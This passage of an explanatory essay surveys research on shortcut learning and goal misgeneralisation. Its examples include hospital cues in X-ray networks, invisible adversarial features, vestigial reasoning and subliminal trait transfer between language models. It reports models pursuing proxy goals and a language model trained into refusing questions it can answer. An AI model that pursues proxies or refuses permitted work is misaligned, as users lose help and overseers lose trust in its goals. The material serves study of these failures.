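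A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Recognising the hospital does not help when all the images come from the same one. On images from Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815.

These figures suggest that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, but they do not show that it could identify the hospital from an image. To find out whether this was possible, the researchers trained a second network only to identify the hospital. It identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The researchers then tested whether pneumonia networks would exploit the difference between the hospitals' images. They assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia,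 but the sets differed in how many of those patients came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the link between hospital and pneumonia was stronger, the networks did better on new images from the same two hospitals and worse on images from Indiana, though the Indiana scores are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. This is stronger evidence that the networks relied on the hospital than their ability to recognise it, because the researchers changed the strength of the link and the networks' performance changed with it.

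The hospital was a local pattern, but it was causally connected to the pneumonia labels. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so illness influenced where and how staff took the X-rays. Part of the link came from labelling, because Mount Sinai images were labelled positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

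Some of the cues that identified a hospital were easy to see, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Others had no obvious name. The second network could usually identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of the picture's 49 regions. Zech and colleagues suspect the cause is differences in how the hospitals process or compress their images. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, which used X-rays from patients with and without COVID-19, suggests that the X-ray device matters. Its networks worked on images from a new hospital if the devices there converted exposure into brightness in the same general way, but not if they used a different type of conversion.

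### Rulers, ink and chest tubes

The ruler that swayed the skin-lesion classifier may be a distant effect of cancer. Cancer makes a lesion look worrying, and doctors presumably measure a lesion more often when it worries them. People often cite the ruler as an obviously irrelevant cue because rulers don't cause cancer, but it will keep predicting cancer wherever doctors have this habit.

Surgeons draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove, and these ink marks can affect how a model classifies the lesion. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a study of a classifier that separated moles from melanomas. The classifier rated several harmless moles as more serious when they had ink marks beside them, and its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, dropped significantly.

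In a clinic, ink and rulers are therefore unwanted patterns rather than causally unconnected ones. People can see them and they carry information, but that information is only the suspicion the doctor already has. Whether a pattern is stable depends on where people use the model. If patients used the same classifier at home, the pattern would be local as well, because few people photograph a mole with a ruler beside it there.

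Zech and colleagues give a clearer example, though they did not test it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube. A classifier could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse, and would do well in any hospital that treats the condition this way. But it could miss the emergency department patients who most need the diagnosis, because they have no tube yet.

### Training on labels that look wrong

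*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on patterns that people cannot see at all, unlike the earlier ones, which were visible once pointed out. The experiment builds on a known weakness of image classifiers. Changing an image too slightly for people to notice can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*, and many had regarded such examples as accidents of high-dimensional mathematics or of limited training data.

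Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the small changes alter features that are useful for classification. For a task with two classes, let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $f$ turn an image $x$ into a number, with an average of zero over all images. The feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0$$

It is *robust* if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary could make to each image:

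$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called *non-robust*. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, because the training score depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

To find out whether non-robust features alone can teach a network anything about ordinary photographs, the researchers did the following.

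1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and ships.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they used a fixed rule that always replaced a given class with the same other class, for example "dog" with "cat".
3. They altered the pixels very slightly until the network classified the photograph as the target class.
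4. They labelled the altered photograph with the target class. To a person, the result was a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs and labels only.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

A person who learned from such a collection would learn nothing useful, or learn to call dogs cats, but the new networks classified many ordinary photographs correctly. The researchers repeated the experiment with a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) replicated the CIFAR-10 results. The table gives the share of ordinary test photographs that each network got right.

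| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset | CIFAR-10, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The scores under the fixed rule are lower but more convincing. With random targets, the small alterations could introduce a visible trace that the new network might learn from. Under the fixed rule, the visible features are consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned to label anything that looks like a dog as a cat would do very well in training and get every ordinary dog wrong. To score 43.7%, the new network must have relied on the invisible features in a large share of the test photographs, even though the visible ones were just as predictive in training.

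The invisible features therefore carried real information about what the photographs showed. They are causally connected to that content, and they worked on ordinary images as well as the altered ones. They are irrelevant only in the sense that people cannot perceive them. The maze agents' reliance on a single colour channel is a milder case, because people can see a channel's brightness when it is displayed separately.

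Not every adversarial example contains a useful feature. Crawford and colleagues also made alterations that fooled the first network but not other networks of the same design with different random seeds. When they trained new networks on these images, the networks did about as well as guessing on ordinary photographs, scoring 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for the fixed rule. These alterations seem to exploit flaws of one network. They were also fragile. Flipping, cropping or recolouring the image restored the correct answer in about 86% of cases, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong class about 95% of the time. They found that the flaws of a single network mattered most when the alteration was very small.

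### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that the invisible features are not noise, but argues that they need not be real properties of the photographed objects. A pattern can also be an *artefact*, which is produced by the method of observation but can still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare shows where the light source was, even though the flare was never in the scene and its shape depends on the lens. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly brought on a visual migraine during bicycle rides. The jagged shapes of the migraine predicted that forest perfectly without being part of it.

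The features that Ilyas and colleagues found could be artefacts, produced jointly by the photographs and the way deep networks process them. But Buckner thinks it would be hasty to dismiss them. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them might not understand the birds' courtship. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flares usually spoil a shot, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in *Star Trek*.

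Buckner relates the question to "grue". People may prefer "green" to "grue" because evolution shaped human senses to notice some similarities and not others. This gives people a practical reason to rely on familiar properties, but it does not show that unfamiliar ones are useless for prediction.

One test Buckner proposes is triangulation. A feature that turns up under many different methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. The evidence on this test is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on images altered to fool one of them, and all five learned something about ordinary photographs, so the features do not depend on one design. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, varied the training method instead. They used training with labels and three methods that learn from images without labels, such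 as filling in missing patches. For each method, they compared a network's accuracy using only robust or only non-robust features with its accuracy using whole images. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy under all four methods, but non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst one. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they help with one kind of training but not much with others.

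This result supports Buckner's suggestion that the features are artefacts, but doesn't settle the matter. Li and colleagues extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which favoured features suited to that kind of training. A real pattern can also be useful for only one task. For example, a bird's markings help to identify its species but not to predict its weight.

The invisible features may also be of several kinds. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish small patterns that accompany visible features from dataset artefacts unrelated to any visible feature. They argue that many non-robust features are of the first kind and may be easier to interpret than adversarial examples suggest.

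More recent work looks for an explanation inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace adversarial examples at least partly to *superposition*, the way a network represents more features than it has units to hold them. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, and if there are more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. If feature $i$ has an overlap $\epsilon_i$ with a target feature, and a change to the image activates feature $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, the target appears to become active by

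$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

If 50 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.2 and each is pushed by 0.1, each contributes only 0.02, but the total is 1, which could be as much as the target feature would show if it were present. In ordinary images, such contributions mostly stay small. An adversary can make them all add in the same direction, and the result looks like noise to a person because the 50 features have nothing else in common.

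Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition directly in small artificial networks, and more of it generally made the networks easier to fool. In a real image network, they could only measure it indirectly. Strong adversarial examples activated about 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as ordinary images did. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from wrongly labelled images because the alterations to those images consist of overlapping combinations of useful features. If so, the invisible pattern would come from how networks store visible features, which would make it more like a lens flare than the bird's plumage. Gorton and Lewis do not draw this comparison, and they did not test their explanation of the mislabelling experiment.

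Training a network on adversarial examples makes it harder to fool and also reduces superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) suggests that this happens because adversarial training removes non-robust features. Elimadi trained small artificial networks to reproduce 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting tried. Networks with ordinary training dropped none at two of the four settings, so the adversarial examples caused the difference. But the weak features were 30 times weaker by design, and a network that ignores them loses very little accuracy. The result fits Elimadi's explanation but is little evidence about features in photographs, which nobody can sort into strong and weak in advance.

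### Text that accompanies reward

Training by reward can also leave text in a model's output that serves no purpose. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and in some training only the answer affects the reward. The policy-gradient update still treats each word of the reasoning as an action, so it makes every word in a rewarded run more likely, including those that did nothing to produce the answer. Some researchers use the term *vestigial reasoning* for text that accompanied reward in training but no longer serves a purpose, by analogy with organs that have lost their function through evolution.

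At first sight, the mathematics seems to rule this out. If the choice of words has no bearing on the reward $R$, the average update to the probability of those words is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right]=\mathbb{E}[R]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right]=0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible words always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. Training does not systematically favour useless text. But it does not systematically remove it either, unless the reward includes a penalty for length. Text that was useful early in training can therefore remain after it has stopped being useful.

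An informal experiment shows how this could happen. A language model had to approve or deny loan applications, and it earned reward when its answer matched a hidden rule, for example one based on the applicant's nationality. Early on, a model that happens to write that the applicant is Canadian may be more likely to approve the loan, so training reinforces the remark. Training also strengthens the direct connection between the application and the answer, until the model no longer needs the remark. When the experimenters made the trained model answer without any reasoning, it was right only slightly less often.

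Training can also make text more common because of what the text leaves out. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a negative income. A model that mentions income will usually reason that a high income is good and give the wrong answer. Reasoning that never mentions income earns more reward, so training reinforces it, even though it doesn't explain the decision.

Human judgements of meaning are a poor guide to what a model uses. Readers find vestigial reasoning meaningful even though it has little effect on the model's answer, and they mistake invisible features in photographs for noise even though these features change the answer completely. Vestigial reasoning is not in itself goal misgeneralisation, because a model can pursue the intended goal whether or not its written reasoning affects its answer.

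Models can also learn from patterns that look meaningless to people when they are trained by imitation rather than reward. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After a second model was trained to reproduce those sequences, it named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls.

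The trait generally passed on only if both models had started from the same weights, or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. If two networks start from the same weights and one is then trained further, a small enough step by the other towards imitating it, on any data, moves the other's weights in a similar direction, including the part that carries the trait. A person could study the numbers closely without finding the preference for owls, and so could most other models, because the pattern depends on the weights of the network that wrote them.

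## What decides which pattern is learned

An agent in the yellow-line maze earns the same reward whether it goes by colour or by shape, so which one it learns depends on its inductive bias. This bias can come from the design of the network, the encoding of its input, the update rule or earlier training. The random seed also affects which one the agent learns in any single run.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves. Some proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. They think almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect the agent to learn the proxy instead of the intended goal if the proxy rests on simpler features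 or can be achieved more often.

### Equally useful cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on data with several equally useful cues. The networks had to sort pictures of a single object on a black background into three classes. In one illustration of the method, each class has its own size, shape and colour, so any of the three cues identifies the class perfectly in training. The objects in class 1 are all small, those in class 2 are all triangles and those in class 3 are all blue. The trained network then sees a small blue triangle. If it answers 1, it is using size; if 2, shape; and if 3, colour.

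The researchers scored each network on every combination of the cues. A network that uses only colour gives the class indicated by colour in 100% of cases and the class indicated by shape in 33.3%, because colour and shape agree in a third of the combinations.

All three kinds of network in the experiment scored close to 100% for colour. Two ignored the other cues, while the third also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking barely changed over ten runs with different starting weights. When the researchers left colour out, size took its place. On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. None of these three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled.

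Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by simplicity, which they measure by the length of a cue's shortest description (its Kolmogorov complexity). According to earlier theoretical work, far more settings of a network's weights compute simple functions than complex ones. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, illustrates this geometrically. In a space of three weights, the settings that satisfy a rule fixing one weight form a surface, while those that satisfy a rule fixing two form only a line, so a search is more likely to reach the surface.

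As a rough illustration, suppose every weight that a rule depends on must fall within a particular tenth of its range. A rule that depends on two weights then occupies a hundredth of the space of possible weights, and one that depends on five occupies a hundred-thousandth, so a random setting of the weights is a thousand times more likely to follow the first rule. Scimeca and colleagues looked for such a difference in real networks. They obtained unpopular solutions by training networks on pictures that could be classified only by using the unpopular cue, and found that these solutions were much rarer in the space of weights than the popular ones.

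The forum post applies the idea to agents. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" is a simpler rule than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". In Monster Gridworld, "collect shields and apples" is simpler than a rule that depends on whether any monsters are left. This is a conjecture, and the post reports no experiments of its own. Even if it is correct, it only explains why networks learn simple rules, not whether those rules are the right ones.

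A comment under the post suggests that the order in which a network learns rules may matter more than how much of the space of possible weights each rule fills. Training moves the weights in small steps from a starting point rather than choosing them at random, and once the network follows a rule that earns nearly all the reward, little remains to push it towards another.

### Features that are quick to learn

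The order of learning could explain a result in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019). A network that could classify images by either a low-level cue or more abstract symbols favoured the low-level cue when both were equally present. On their own, the symbols took by far the longest to learn, and each of the other cues took fewer than 100 passes through the training data. When the experimenters added false patterns to the low-level cue, the network began to use the symbols as well.

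For the maze agents, colour is the quicker feature in this sense, because it is already in the input and shape is not. An object's size on the screen also matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes images that each contained a circle and a square, both of which predicted the class. When they predicted it equally well, a standard image network became more biased towards one of them as that object covered more pixels. If one covered four times as much of the image as the other, the network favoured the larger one even when it predicted the class less reliably. Inductive bias can therefore decide between equally predictive features and also outweigh a small difference in how predictive they are. This may be one reason why classifiers rely on backgrounds such as snow instead of the smaller animal in front.

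### Texture and shape in photographs

For several years, the best-known inductive bias of image networks was a preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues reported it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), which tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), networks that apply the same small filters all over an image. The researchers used software to put the surface of one thing on another, such as an elephant's skin on a cat, and asked people and networks to name the result. People answered almost entirely by shape. The networks, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their design, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023).

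In ordinary photographs, elephants have both an elephant's shape and its skin, so a network can label them correctly from either cue. Geirhos and colleagues also made a version of ImageNet that kept the original shapes but randomised the textures. As *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) recounts, networks trained on these images relied more on shape and were more robust to image corruption. So even on the original account, CNNs' preference for texture was not fixed.

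More recently, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed that ordinary CNNs prefer texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they found several faults in the cat-and-elephant test. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture than shape to work with. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

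Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy networks kept. They shuffled a 3 × 3 grid of tiles to disrupt overall shape, shuffled a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on unaltered pictures. ResNet50 is a widely used CNN, and CLIP is a network trained on images paired with text.

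| Feature disrupted | People | ResNet50, basic training | ResNet50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

The researchers conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than texture. But the comparison between the rows is less fair than it looks, because the two changes to the pictures were not equally severe. By the researchers' own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so a larger drop in accuracy was to be expected from the shuffle. Comparisons along a row are safer. The two ResNet50 columns have the same design but different training, and the modern version kept more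 than twice as much of its accuracy when the tiles were shuffled finely.

The training data also affect which pattern a model learns. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same design on other kinds of image, medical classifiers relied more on colour, and classifiers of aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, so texture is a sensible cue for identifying them.

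Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the way the original test turned answers into a preference. It counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that matched the shape and $n_t$ the number that matched the texture. A network that recognises the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% gets the same score as one that manages only 8% and 2%. The test also restricted networks to a short list of answers. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose among all the classes they knew, their first answer matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. In about three quarters of the images, then, the networks' first choice was something else entirely. People disagreed with each other about many of the textures too.

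Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images, each showing either a clear shape without texture or a clear texture without shape. On these, an ordinary ResNet50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old test. This result removes much of the evidence for a texture bias. But because no image contains both cues, the new test measures only how well a network recognises each one separately. A network that recognises both equally well might still follow one of them when they conflict.

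### Proxies that pay off more often

Some goals give an agent feedback more often than others. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care about food and love. People can tell several times a day whether they have eaten well, but it takes years to find out how many grandchildren they will have. Langosco and colleagues also cite Singh and colleagues, who found in 2010 that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it.

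Keys and Chests is the closest example among the games, because fetching a key is an intermediate success on the way to each reward. In training, the reward for opening a chest also reinforced the earlier moves that fetched the key. The agent's hoarding of keys is only weak evidence for this explanation, because "collect every key" is also simpler than a rule that compares the number of keys with the number of chests.

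### Goals that outlast their training

An agent's earlier training can also determine what it learns next. Brown and Young studied this in mazes of 8 × 8 cells, where an agent earned 1 for reaching an object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which produced another 96 agents. Their main analysis covers all 108 agents.

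None of the 108 agents had ever had to choose between two objects. The researchers offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, including some in a new colour and two new shapes. Each agent had 100 episodes with each of the 276 pairs.

Training did not require these choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred a red ring to a blue cross, the blue cross to a black plus, and the black plus to the red ring. To find out whether the preferences fitted together, Brown and Young used Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. For each agent, every object gets a score $V$, and the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference:

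$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

If A's score is 100 points higher, the agent chooses A 64% of the time. The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they predicted the favourite correctly 89.7% of the time, averaged over a larger group of about 300 agents that included some trained with a second, worthless object. The agents' preferences were largely consistent, since 24 scores were enough to predict most of 276 choices.

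On average, shape influenced the choices more than colour, but the result depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had less influence than any other feature.

Goals learned early in training persisted after the reward changed. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds at the end, although neither had earned it reward during the 3 million steps of the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the first also interfered with learning the second. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

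A likely reason is that an agent that already goes to red things will find the red cross without learning anything about crosses. In some of these cases, the agent's reward did not dip when the goal changed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions a parallel in animals that psychologists call *blocking*. An animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a second signal predicts the food just as well.

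### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model, called *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training changes them. The numbers are latent variables, so nobody can read them directly from the network.

In the simplest version, each feature $f$ has a latent variable $w_f$ and a fixed *saliency* $s_f$. The value of an object is the sum over its features,

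$$v=\sum_f s_f\,w_f,$$

and the probability that the agent goes to the object when it is alone in the maze is $e^v/(1+e^v)$. Training raises the latent variables of the goal's features, each in proportion to its saliency, until the goal reaches a target value $V$. The target is finite because the model assumes that agents never pursue their goals perfectly.

Suppose colour has a saliency of 1 and shape a saliency of 2, and both latent variables start at zero. Training raises the variable for shape twice as fast, so the two end at $x$ and $2x$. The goal's value is then $1\cdot x+2\cdot 2x=5x$, of which colour supplies $x$ and shape supplies $4x$. An object that shares only the goal's colour therefore gets 0.2 of the goal's value, and one that shares only its shape gets 0.8. Shape contributes four times as much as colour, with only twice the saliency, because saliency increases both how fast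 the agent learns about a feature and how strongly the feature then affects its behaviour.

The value of $V$ that fitted the real agents was about 1.43, which makes the two objects differ by 0.86. If the agent were offered both, it would go to the one with the right shape about 70% of the time when it reached either one.

The same arithmetic reproduces the effects of a second stage of training, in which the new goal has the old colour but a new shape, also with a saliency of 2. The colour already gives the new goal a value of $0.2V$, so training has to add only $0.8V$. As before, a fifth of that goes to the colour and four fifths to the new shape.

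| Contribution to an object's value | After the first goal | After both goals | After the second goal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared colour | 0.20 V | 0.36 V | 0.20 V |
| First shape | 0.80 V | 0.80 V | 0 |
| Second shape | 0 | 0.64 V | 0.80 V |

The first shape keeps its full value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The shared colour gains value, and the second shape ends up with less value than it would have had without the first stage. The agent therefore values the first shape more than the second, even though its most recent training rewarded only the second.

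In the full model, a matrix $S$ takes the place of the separate saliencies, so that training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. If $\phi$ lists the features of the goal and $\phi'$ those of another object, with 1 for each feature present and 0 for the rest, then training on the goal from zero gives the other object a value of

$$V\,\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{T}\phi}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}.$$

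In the worked example, the numerator is 1 for the shared colour or 4 for the shared shape, and the denominator is 5. Brown and Young fitted the matrix to their agents' choices. The entries measuring each feature's strength were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Red falls between crosses and diamonds, which matches the behaviour of the agents trained on a red cross and a red diamond.

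The model has 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents. It correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how the researchers treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance. Predictions were clearly worse when the model used only the last goal. They were almost as good when it used both goals but not their order, so the order of training had a real but fairly small effect.

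### Why shape won in one maze and colour in another

Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to their use of CNNs, which other researchers have also found to favour shape over colour. CNNs can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that went to the yellow gem used them too. Several other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

- **Image quality.** Brown and Young's agents received images of 128 by 128 pixels, and every object filled a cell of 16 by 16. In the original yellow-line maze, objects were often too small to show a clear shape. But the yellow gem also attracted agents in the simplified maze, where both shapes were large enough to see.
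- **Colour channels.** Some of the yellow-line agents seem to have relied on the green channel, where a red line does not appear. Brown and Young used red and blue, which have one channel each, and black, which has none.
- **Background.** Their agents learned to find black objects, so the floor of the maze cannot have been black. On a pale floor, a red cross and a blue cross would both leave a dark cross in the green channel. An agent that used that channel would find crosses of either colour and appear to prefer shape.
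- **The shapes themselves.** Diamonds had less influence than red, and crosses had more. The yellow-line test compared one shape with one colour, and a thin diagonal line may simply be a weak feature.

No experiment has varied these one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Brown and Young's result averages over many goals, and the yellow-line result is a single comparison, so they do not contradict each other. Neither supports a general rule that agents prefer colour over shape or the reverse.

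### When chance decides

When Scimeca and colleagues trained models on pictures, all ten sets of starting weights led to a preference for colour. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments, changing the random seed could change which object an agent preferred. The results may differ because of how much easier one feature was to learn than the other. Colour was much easier to learn than shape in the pictures, so the starting weights made little difference. The red and green channels are equally good for finding a yellow line on a black background, so a small random difference at the start of training can determine which one the agent uses.

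Larger models are also sensitive to the seed. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this in their 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. According to Ramanauskas and Şimşek, D'Amour's team retrained models in several fields, with several kinds of input, and changed only the seed. The copies did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on data unlike the training data. In machine learning this is usually called underspecification, meaning that the training procedure does not determine which of several equally good models it will produce. Sellam and colleagues found it in language models in 2021, and a few of their copies stood out from the rest on a measure of gender bias.

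Engineers usually choose between models by their scores on ordinary test data, where these copies agree. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so chance may partly explain some of their results, such as the contrast between the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent. Their averages over many agents are more reliable.

### How a small lead grows

A slight preference at the start of training need not stay slight. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved this for a simplified model that contains several fixed policies and picks one of them at random for each task. Policy $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the choices, which comes from a score $\eta_i$ through the softmax formula. Training changes only the scores. If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$, and the whole mixture earns $\bar R=\sum_i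 w_i r_i$, then the policy gradient changes each score at the rate

$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i-\bar R).$$

The theorem applies when the policies do not all earn the same reward. The share of every policy that earns less than the best one then shrinks towards zero. When two policies tie for best, the ratio of the initially larger share to the smaller one always increases.

A single step with three policies shows why. Suppose A and B each earn a reward of 1, C earns nothing, and the shares of A, B and C are 50%, 30% and 20%. The average reward is 0.8.

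| Policy | Share before | Reward | Change in score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 53.1% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 30.6% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 | 16.4% |

A and B both earn 0.2 more than average, but the model chooses A more often, so training raises A's score more. The ratio of A to B rises from 1.67 to 1.73. If we continue in very small steps until C's share has fallen to 1%, A has about 78% and B about 21%, a ratio of nearly four to one, even though A never earned more than B.

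This result depends on C, because if every policy earned the same reward, $r_i-\bar R$ would be zero for all of them and no share would change. It also depends on the update rule. Under a variant called the natural gradient, A and B would both grow relative to C, but the ratio between them would stay at 1.67.

The toy maze agent has one weight for colour and one for shape, and training left the gap between them unchanged. The agent responds to both features at the same time, so every reward strengthens both weights equally. In the mixture, the gap grows because the agent follows one policy at a time and a reward strengthens only that policy. Real networks probably fall between these two cases, since their rules share weights and also change during training.

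Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea of competing policies on a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They labelled multiple-choice science questions as belonging to set A or set B, with no other difference between the sets. They then taught the model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions from set A correctly and refuses those from set B, while "Bob" does the opposite. Afterwards, the model answered as each character about half the time.

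Next, they trained the model on questions from set A only, rewarding correct answers. The reward did not depend on the characters. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on set A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on set B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on set B instead produced the reverse, and three other language models behaved the same way.

The model could still answer the questions in set B, since they were the same questions. Reward on set A had strengthened everything Alice does, including her refusals on set B, which had never earned any reward. Because Alice earns more than Bob on set A, the experiment illustrates the half of the theorem in which the better-rewarded policy takes over. It does not test the claim about tied policies. The researchers also built the two characters into the model, so the result shows what reward does to such a mixture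 but not how often ordinary training creates one.

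## Unintended patterns in language models

For a language model, the situation is a text and each act is the choice of the next word or part of a word. The feedback is often a grade for the finished answer, which may be given by a person, another model or a program that runs tests. If two patterns earn equally good grades in training, the grades cannot determine which one the model learns, just as a reward of 10 did not distinguish colour from shape. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the feedback was correct, and this is often harder to tell for a language model than in a maze.

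### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found a small case that involves no reward. They used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. They left the weights unchanged and put ten worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues. In each example, a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as $j+o-6$. The computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer.

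The researchers then tried expressions with up to three unknowns. Gopher handled one unknown and three unknowns correctly. When given $6+2$, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied that it was 6.

At least three rules fit the ten examples. The table shows how many questions each rule would lead the model to ask.

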